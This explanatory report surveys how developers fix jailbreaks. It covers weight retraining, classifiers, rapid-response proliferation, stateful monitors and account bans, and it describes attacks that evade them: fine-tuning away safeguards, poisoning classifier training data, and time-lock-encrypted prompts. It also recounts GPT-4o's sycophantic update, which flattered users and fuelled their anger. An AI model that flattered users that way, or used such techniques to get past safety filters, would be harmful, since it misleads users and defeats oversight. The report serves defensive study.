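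OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. It also made progress on jailbreaks, which GPT-5.6 had not. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Half the prompts in a broader, fixed test came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused most of them. It also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapt during a conversation.

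These are a company's tests of its own product, and Astra differs from Sol in much more than its safety training. SEMA-Auto, when trained against Astra, still jailbroke it on more than a third of HarmBench requests. But Astra shows that a model can become harder to jailbreak without becoming less useful.

A developer cannot tell which of these outcomes it has without testing for both, which takes extra time. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines over-refusal and harmful answers together because a model can look safe on tests for harmful answers just by refusing more.

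### From a reported jailbreak to a release

Suppose that someone reports a jailbreak and the developer decides to fix it in the weights. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff reproduce the jailbreak. They run it several times, because replies vary, and check whether it works on other requests.
2. They collect training data, including variations on the attack, good replies to them, and harmless requests that look similar.
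3. They train the model and check whether the jailbreak and its variations still work.
4. They repeat the safety and ability tests, including tests on jailbreaks fixed earlier.
5. They release the new version to a small share of users, watch the results and then release it to everyone.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT updates. Staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine the successful ones in a single model. That model has to pass automatic tests of ability and behaviour, and safety tests that can block the launch. Experts also talk to it. If it does well, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old version.

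A fix for one jailbreak needs most of the same testing as a larger update, so a developer has good reason to release several fixes together. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, though these mainly concerned personality and helpfulness.

Astra's testing also included jailbreaks from earlier periods. Such regression tests matter because behaviors share weights, so later training can undo a fix just as it can cause other side effects. The list of old jailbreaks to check gets longer with every round, although a program can run most of the tests.

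### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update was not meant to stop jailbreaks, but it shows that an update can change a model's behaviour in ways that the developer's tests miss.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

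The automatic tests looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive results. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it partly measured whether users enjoyed the replies.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

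OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it still had the old weights and ran the model on its own servers. Reversing a jailbreak patch would also restore the jailbreak, so the developer would have to choose between the jailbreak and the patch's side effects until it had a better version. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and planned an extra trial phase for some updates. These precautions make a repeat less likely but can slow later updates.

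### How long repairs have taken

Most published repair times are for changes outside the main model. The table includes two cases from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), one from Townsend in SecurityWeek, and one from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.

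| Weakness | What the developer changed | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, found by CAISI | The product | Within one business day | OpenAI |
| AgentForger, a flaw in an OpenAI agent product | The product | June 4 to June 8 | Townsend |
| A technique for getting hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | A safety filter | 18 days from export controls to their removal | Tom's Hardware |
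| More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biology safeguards, found by UK AISI | Product settings, enforcement and classifiers | Repeated rounds from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week | OpenAI |
| Jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, found by four private teams | Policies and outer safeguards | More than a month of testing and fixes before launch | OpenAI |
| Weak refusals of hacking jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol | The weights, in a new model | Eight weeks between the releases of Sol and Astra | OpenAI |

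These times measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The two quickest repairs dealt with flaws in software products. For example, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a prompt injection and worked about half the time.

The 18 days for Fable 5 include a dispute with the US government, so the filter itself may have taken much less time. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, after Amazon researchers had flagged the technique, and CAISI reviewed the new filter before the controls were lifted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that some US organisations regained access to a related model, Mythos 5, before Fable 5 returned to the public. It is also doubtful whether the technique was a jailbreak. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, quotes a cybersecurity chief executive who said that the research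 had been for defence.

Only the last case in the table involves retraining the main model. The eight weeks are the time between two launches, and OpenAI may have started some of the work on Astra before Sol came out. None of these documents gives the time from a reported jailbreak to new weights that stop it.

A developer can also mark a report as fixed when the weakness remains. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises an account in IEEE Spectrum by a researcher who found seven jailbreaks with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and described them in July. Two worked on Claude, and he says that Anthropic marked them as "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, he tried one of the two again and found that the same prompts still worked. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic's fix failed, covered only some versions or disappeared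 in a later update.

Outside testers can have trouble checking a repair even when the developer cooperates. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

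### The attacker's clock

Automated attacks take less time than most of these repairs. In 2023, PAIR took about half a minute to jailbreak Vicuna. Newer targets take more work, but RedDarwin's agent still developed a candidate attack in about seven hours on average.

The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model has also risen for some targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers needed ten minutes to find and apply a known universal jailbreak for biological weapons requests on the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Progress was uneven across types of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes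 for other harmful requests.

An expert who works 40 hours a week and needs seven hours per jailbreak could find about 45 in the eight weeks between Sol and Astra. At ten minutes each, the same working hours would produce nearly 2,000. Real searches would not keep up a steady rate, since many of the results would be variations on one idea. But a developer that retrained its model separately for every jailbreak would fall behind.

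Retraining can keep pace only if each update also makes the next jailbreak harder to find. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours suggests this is possible. The institute credits better safety training along with monitoring and faster responses to reports, but it did not measure how much each contributed. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

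### Copies the developer can replace

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can switch users to new weights without them installing anything. OpenAI regularly changes its models after launch. In its system cards, it warns that scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch.

Some business customers prefer a fixed version of a model. They may have built software around the exact format of its replies or tested it for a particular job, and an update could break the software or make the test results out of date. The GPT-4o episode also gives them a sensible reason to wait before accepting an update. Developers therefore offer dated versions that stay the same for a time. A patch to the newest version does not protect customers who stay on an older one. The developer can retrain the old version too, add outside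 filters, or set a date for retiring it, but each of these interferes with the stability the customer wanted.

Developers also host copies that customers have fine-tuned. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found that such training could remove safeguards from models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune, even where the company screened the training data. The resulting models gave detailed answers to nearly all kinds of harmful request. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge scored about as well as before. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

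Fine-tuning can get around refusal training without a jailbreak of the original model. But the developer still controls the fine-tuned copies. It can screen the training data more strictly, test the finished models, delete them or stop offering fine-tuning.

### Downloaded weights

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot delete the old one from other people's computers, so the update protects only the copies whose operators install it. A business that uses the model to answer customers has a good reason to install it, since a jailbreak could embarrass the business or expose its data, but someone who downloaded the model to do harm has no such reason to give up the old version.

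People who want harmful answers from an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because they can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing and turn off any monitoring that came with it. Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs on open-weight models took an average of 15 minutes on H100 GPUs. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Removing refusals does not give a model new knowledge, so the danger depends on what the model can already do. The best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025, according to external data cited by the UK AI Security Institute.

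A delay of some months can still be useful. The institute calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders can use a new ability to prepare before attackers get cheap access to it. For example, a software company might use a closed model to find and repair flaws in its own code. Strong safeguards on the closed model help preserve this period, but only until an equally capable open model is available.

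Open-weight models are also convenient for attacking other models. A company that hosts a model can close the account of someone who uses it to write jailbreaks, but it can't cut off someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. That user can also train the model to stop refusing to write jailbreaks, as Panfilov and colleagues did. When the target models improve, the user can switch to a newer open-weight model, and the developers of closed targets don't control when one is released.

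### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering with the weights. In one approach, which resembles adversarial training, the developer simulates a fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the model so that the attack makes little progress. The aim is that an attacker's fine-tuning would make the model useless, or at least become very expensive, before it made the model harmful.

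Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that none of the methods proposed so far had proved robust. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined five of them and found that they failed against simple attacks, including some that involve no fine-tuning. The designers of two of the methods had assumed that an attacker would need to train the model further to make it harmful, but an attacker who finds a way to use abilities already in the model doesn't need to. One combination of defences held up better than the others, so progress may be possible, but it was still vulnerable.

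Progress is hard to judge because researchers use different attacks, assume different attackers and measure success in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and reports results for nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Developers also rarely publish such tests before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

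Removing dangerous material before pretraining has given more encouraging results. If a model never learned how to make a particular weapon, making it more willing to answer does not supply the missing knowledge. The attacker has to find suitable text and train the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models built this way, and they appeared to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier researchers had tried on their own safeguards.

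*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that even a fine-tuning attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model can therefore resist retraining better than any earlier model and still be easy for a determined attacker to retrain. The UK AI Security Institute regards the evidence for filtering training data as early, and it is unclear how precisely developers can remove dangerous knowledge without losing useful knowledge. Filtering suits topics that depend on specialised information, but it offers much less protection against harassment or fraud, which mostly require fluent writing.

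Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so adding it to a finished model requires a new pretraining run, the most expensive kind of retraining. The new run protects only the new model, and the unfiltered version remains on every computer where someone has saved it.

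## Defences that can be changed without retraining the model

The quickest documented repairs did not change the main model's weights. A developer can instead edit the instructions the model receives, retrain a separate classifier that screens its messages, watch for suspicious patterns across conversations, or restrict who may use it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that published jailbreaks often stop working soon afterwards partly because the company can filter out the prompt without fully retraining the model.

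### System instructions

The simplest patch is a sentence added to the system prompt. It takes effect as soon as the developer's servers use the new text, which is why OpenAI could reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy quickly. The developer still has to test the sentence, because it affects every conversation and may make the model refuse harmless requests.

Such instructions can work well against an attacker that relies on persuasion, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the Hagendorff experiment. But the model still has to weigh the instructions against the attacker's text, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past them almost every time.

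An instruction that protects one model may do little for another. A business that uses many models would have to find a good instruction for each, which takes a lot of testing. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) proposes optimising defences on a few models, then giving every other model the defence found for whichever of those few behaves most like it.

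### Classifiers trained from written rules

Because a safety classifier can only block or allow messages, retraining it cannot make the main model worse at translation or mathematics. The retrained classifier can still block harmless requests, so the developer has to test for that.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data come from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team turned the rules into a classifier as follows:

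1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote questions for each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Language models and other programs translated these examples, reworded them and put them into known jailbreak styles.
3. An attacker model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks.
4. The team added harmless text from other sources, so that the classifiers would learn what not to block.
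5. They trained one classifier on the prompts and another on the replies.

To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and trains the classifiers again.

The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it gives a score s for how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The system stops the reply at token T if

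max(s₁, s₂, … s_T) > threshold

The maximum matters because the system cannot take back what the user has already read. A software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one tester seem to have beaten the classifiers completely.

### What human testers found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic estimates that participants spent over 3,000 hours on the task. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

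Universal jailbreaks matter most for weapons because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume, based on their most successful tester, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each step. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process only 0.6¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because once it works for one step, it will probably work for the next.

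However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. The team then built a more practical version, covering only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. They tested it on jailbreaks held out from training, some of them new. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

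The low refusal rate depended on covering a single subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

In a separate public challenge, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two used several jailbreaks each. Even so, the attackers' task was much harder than it would have been against the model's own refusals.

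### The second generation

The first classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, so they could miss harm apparent only from reading both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to check the replies.

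To reduce computation, the team screened all traffic with a simple first stage and sent only suspicious exchanges to the classifier that needed more computation. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a small formula that calculates a weighted sum of the main model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

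The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

A probe and an external classifier worked better together than two external classifiers did, because they made different mistakes.

This table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives on more than five of eight questions.

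| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a large amount of computing. Anthropic puts the computing it adds at about 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4. The company also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation system in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

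The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but if discoveries were independent, there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. However, they found no universal jailbreak in the final system, after finding four in the rebuilt first-generation system.

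Jailbreaks that get past classifiers can make the model less useful. Two attacks on the first generation of classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. An attacker may therefore get a worse answer than the model could have given, without knowing enough to notice.

A probe is less independent of the main model than an ordinary classifier is, because it depends on that model's activations. Developers will probably have to train a new probe whenever they retrain the model.

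### Turning one observed attack into many

Constitutional Classifiers try to prepare for attacks in advance. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the opposite assumption, that some attacks will succeed and the developer should learn from them quickly. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer notices a successful jailbreak, perhaps by checking replies after users have received them.
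2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes similar ones for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The developer trains an input classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it refuses no more harmless prompts than before.

The researchers tried this with six kinds of attack, including PAIR and a multi-turn attack called Crescendo, against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. They trained Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, on variants written by Llama 3.1 70B, which made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack. When they had observed only one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on average, and by 93.6% on altered versions of the attacks that the classifier had not seen.

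When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks of both types still succeeded about 12% of the time. When they added all the variants, the rate fell to about 1.3%. They also tested four other ways to use the examples. One had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well on attacks like those observed but much less well on altered versions. Another had a model write a protective instruction to attach to each prompt. This method did comparatively well without the variants but gained little from them.

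These results are from 2024, and the altered attacks were still related to attacks that the developer had seen. The test sets were also fixed, so no attacker model searched for a way around the updated classifier. But the basic method has lasted. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rapid Response is part of the stricter safeguards Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, which are described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025).

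Huang and colleagues repeated the method with a newer classifier, Llama Guard 4, and three of the original kinds of attack. They trained it until it correctly classified at least 90% of held-out examples of each kind. They also found that someone who submits jailbreaks that corrupt 1% of the training data can make the updated classifier block harmless questions or miss real attacks. A developer who automates the whole process to save time therefore takes this risk, but checking the generated examples slows the response. GPT and Claude refused to write the variants, so the researchers used Gemini.

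Training the classifier costs almost nothing. Huang and colleagues used 6,000 examples and a classifier with 12 billion parameters. If each example has 1,000 tokens, the 6ND rule gives

6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

On one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, that takes about 18 minutes and costs about 60 cents. A short fine-tune of the main model is also cheap, so the main advantage of updating a classifier is that it requires less testing.

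Peng and colleagues list the conditions under which a fast response is enough. The developer has to find the jailbreak soon after it appears and update the system before many people have used the jailbreak. Each failure must also do little damage. If an attacker needs weeks of help, a patch on the second day may prevent most of the harm, but it comes too late if a single reply gives the attacker everything they need.

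### Monitoring across conversations

An ordinary classifier judges each query alone, so an attacker can keep sending slightly different versions until one gets through. A stateful classifier also uses a record of earlier queries. If xₜ is the latest query and Sₜ₋₁ is the record so far, the two kinds of classifier work like this:

ordinary decision = C(xₜ)

stateful decision = C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁), after which the system adds xₜ to the record

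*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that groups queries by meaning. The monitor turns each query into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of each existing group. The query joins the closest group if their similarity is at least 0.6, and otherwise starts a new one. Once a group has five members, a second language model reads a sample of them together and decides whether they look like an attack. If so, the system blocks every later query that falls into the group.

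The researchers attacked this system with PAIR and with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method whose only feedback is whether each query was blocked. They used 35 harmful requests and allowed PAIR up to 9,600 queries for each. With an ordinary classifier, PAIR got past the defence on 80% of requests and Boundary Point Jailbreaking on 77%. With the monitor added, the rates fell to 9% and 0%. The researchers did not check how a model would have answered, so these figures measure only whether the defence let the harmful request through.

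The developer can change the monitor's similarity threshold, group size or instructions to the second model without changing the main model. Monitoring is most useful against attacks that search for a jailbreak by querying the target, such as PAIR, TAP and Red-TTT. It can also help against attacks that divide a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, which was the main purpose of earlier monitors of this kind. But the monitor has few messages to examine when an attacker develops a jailbreak on an open-weight model and sends the target only the finished prompt. SEMA-Auto, which needs about three messages per conversation after training, might also send too few to reach the group size.

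Many people ask similar harmless questions, so a monitor that blocks groups of similar queries can refuse these users along with the attacker. The monitor also has to record everyone's queries, because an attacker can spread a search over many accounts.

### Account limits and bans

A company can change a limit on queries without retraining the model. If each account may send 50 messages a day, the 120 queries that Red-TTT uses for one request would run into a third day. The limit would not stop someone who already has a working prompt.

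Bans make failed attempts expensive. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, that the company notices every failure, and that it closes an account after ten. The chance of a success before the ban is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The attacker then needs about ten accounts on average for one success. If retraining or a better classifier lowers the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about a hundred. Banning accounts therefore helps more when the model is already hard to jailbreak. It helps less if new accounts are easy to get, so companies may want to check who is opening them.

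An automatic ban can also catch innocent people. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of queries, someone who sends 10,000 queries will receive about five flags, and a biologist will probably receive more. Companies can have staff review accounts before closing them, but this takes longer.

Anthropic also uses account rules to reduce the harm from false alarms. According to its report on the stricter safeguards, it lets some users work without the classifiers after checking their organisation, policy compliance and security. This helps legitimate researchers but makes their accounts valuable to attackers. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials and new jailbreaks.

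### Combining defences, and what they leave uncovered

Since each defence hinders different attacks, developers usually combine them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, including safety instructions and classifiers for prompts and replies. They gave attacks of the same type the same number of queries. No single defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations made the models much safer with little loss of quality in ordinary answers. The main comparison used two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, though the researchers report that the defences also worked on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All the attacks were single prompts, so the study does not show how well the combinations would work against attacks spread over a long conversation.

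Classifiers are models too, and automated attacks have succeeded against them, including an intermediate version of Anthropic's second system and, after some adaptation, the monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested. The developer can retrain the classifier, but then has the same problem of narrow fixes as with the main model.

Most classifiers of this kind also cover only chosen subjects and rely on the model to refuse other harmful requests. A developer can write rules for more subjects, but each new subject adds cases that are hard to judge and more chances to refuse something harmless. Wrongful refusals may be harder to keep rare for harassment or fraud, where harmful text often looks much like ordinary text.

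Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the system prompt and switch off the classifiers, and has no account that a provider could ban. A business that hosts the same model for customers can still use all three defences.

### A proof that weak filters must fail on some models

Better classifiers may not close all the remaining gaps. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much weaker than the model it guards cannot always close them. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), states the assumptions slightly differently but reaches the same main result.

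The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a predictable amount of time to solve but that its maker can solve quickly. The best-known version chooses a number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping the remainder after division by n. Cryptographers assume that nobody can speed this up much without knowing p and q, even with many computers. The puzzle's maker knows them and can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

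For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows only that n = 33 squares 2 ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 33 each time, and gets 16. The maker calculates that (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 and that 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 20, so the answer is 2⁴, which is also 16. Anyone could find the primes in this example, but when they are very large, only the maker can use the shortcut.

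The argument then runs as follows:

1. A filter has to accept ordinary prompts, and there are very many of them.
2. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request can both be made to look like random numbers.
3. A language model uses random numbers to choose among possible next words. The attacker uses the disguised numbers for those choices and so produces an ordinary-looking prompt.
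4. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to tell this prompt from an innocent one, and it does not have time.
5. The guarded model has more time. It works out which random numbers produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and the published version also assumes that one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both assumptions are widely believed by cryptographers but have not been proved. Quantum computers would break time-lock puzzles based on primes, though other kinds may survive. The theorem also applies only to filters that are much faster than the model and cannot use its weights or internal calculations.

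The last step is the furthest from practice, because no ordinary chatbot is known to decode prompts in this way. The proof constructs a model that does, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that its behaviour may seem contrived. They reply that anyone who has to filter models without inspecting them needs a method that works on every model, so one exception is enough to rule out a guarantee. They add that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. But the theorem gives no estimate of how often a filter will fail on a particular chatbot, or how much effort an attack would take.

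The 2025 paper has two further results that hold even for much more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key for encrypting requests. They matter to a developer who suspects that a model is working against them, but they don't apply to an ordinary jailbreak, where the model has no such arrangement with the user.

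Filters on replies have more information than filters on prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a reply filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about replies concerns harm that is difficult to judge, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof and makes clear that the proof constructs both a new model and a new standard of harm, under which replies that used to count as harmless can become harmful. The result therefore leaves open how well a filter could enforce a fixed, familiar standard, such as a ban on plain instructions for making a nerve agent.

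Greg Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the work shows people cannot align language models "externally without understanding how they work inside". The theorem, under its assumptions, supports this as a claim about guarantees for every possible model. It does not cover Anthropic's probes, which use the model's internal calculations, but it does not show that probes are safe either. The published paper also concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but the proof supports this only for someone who needs a guarantee. A filter that adds 1% to the cost of running the model can still be very useful to a developer who wants to stop most attacks at a reasonable price.
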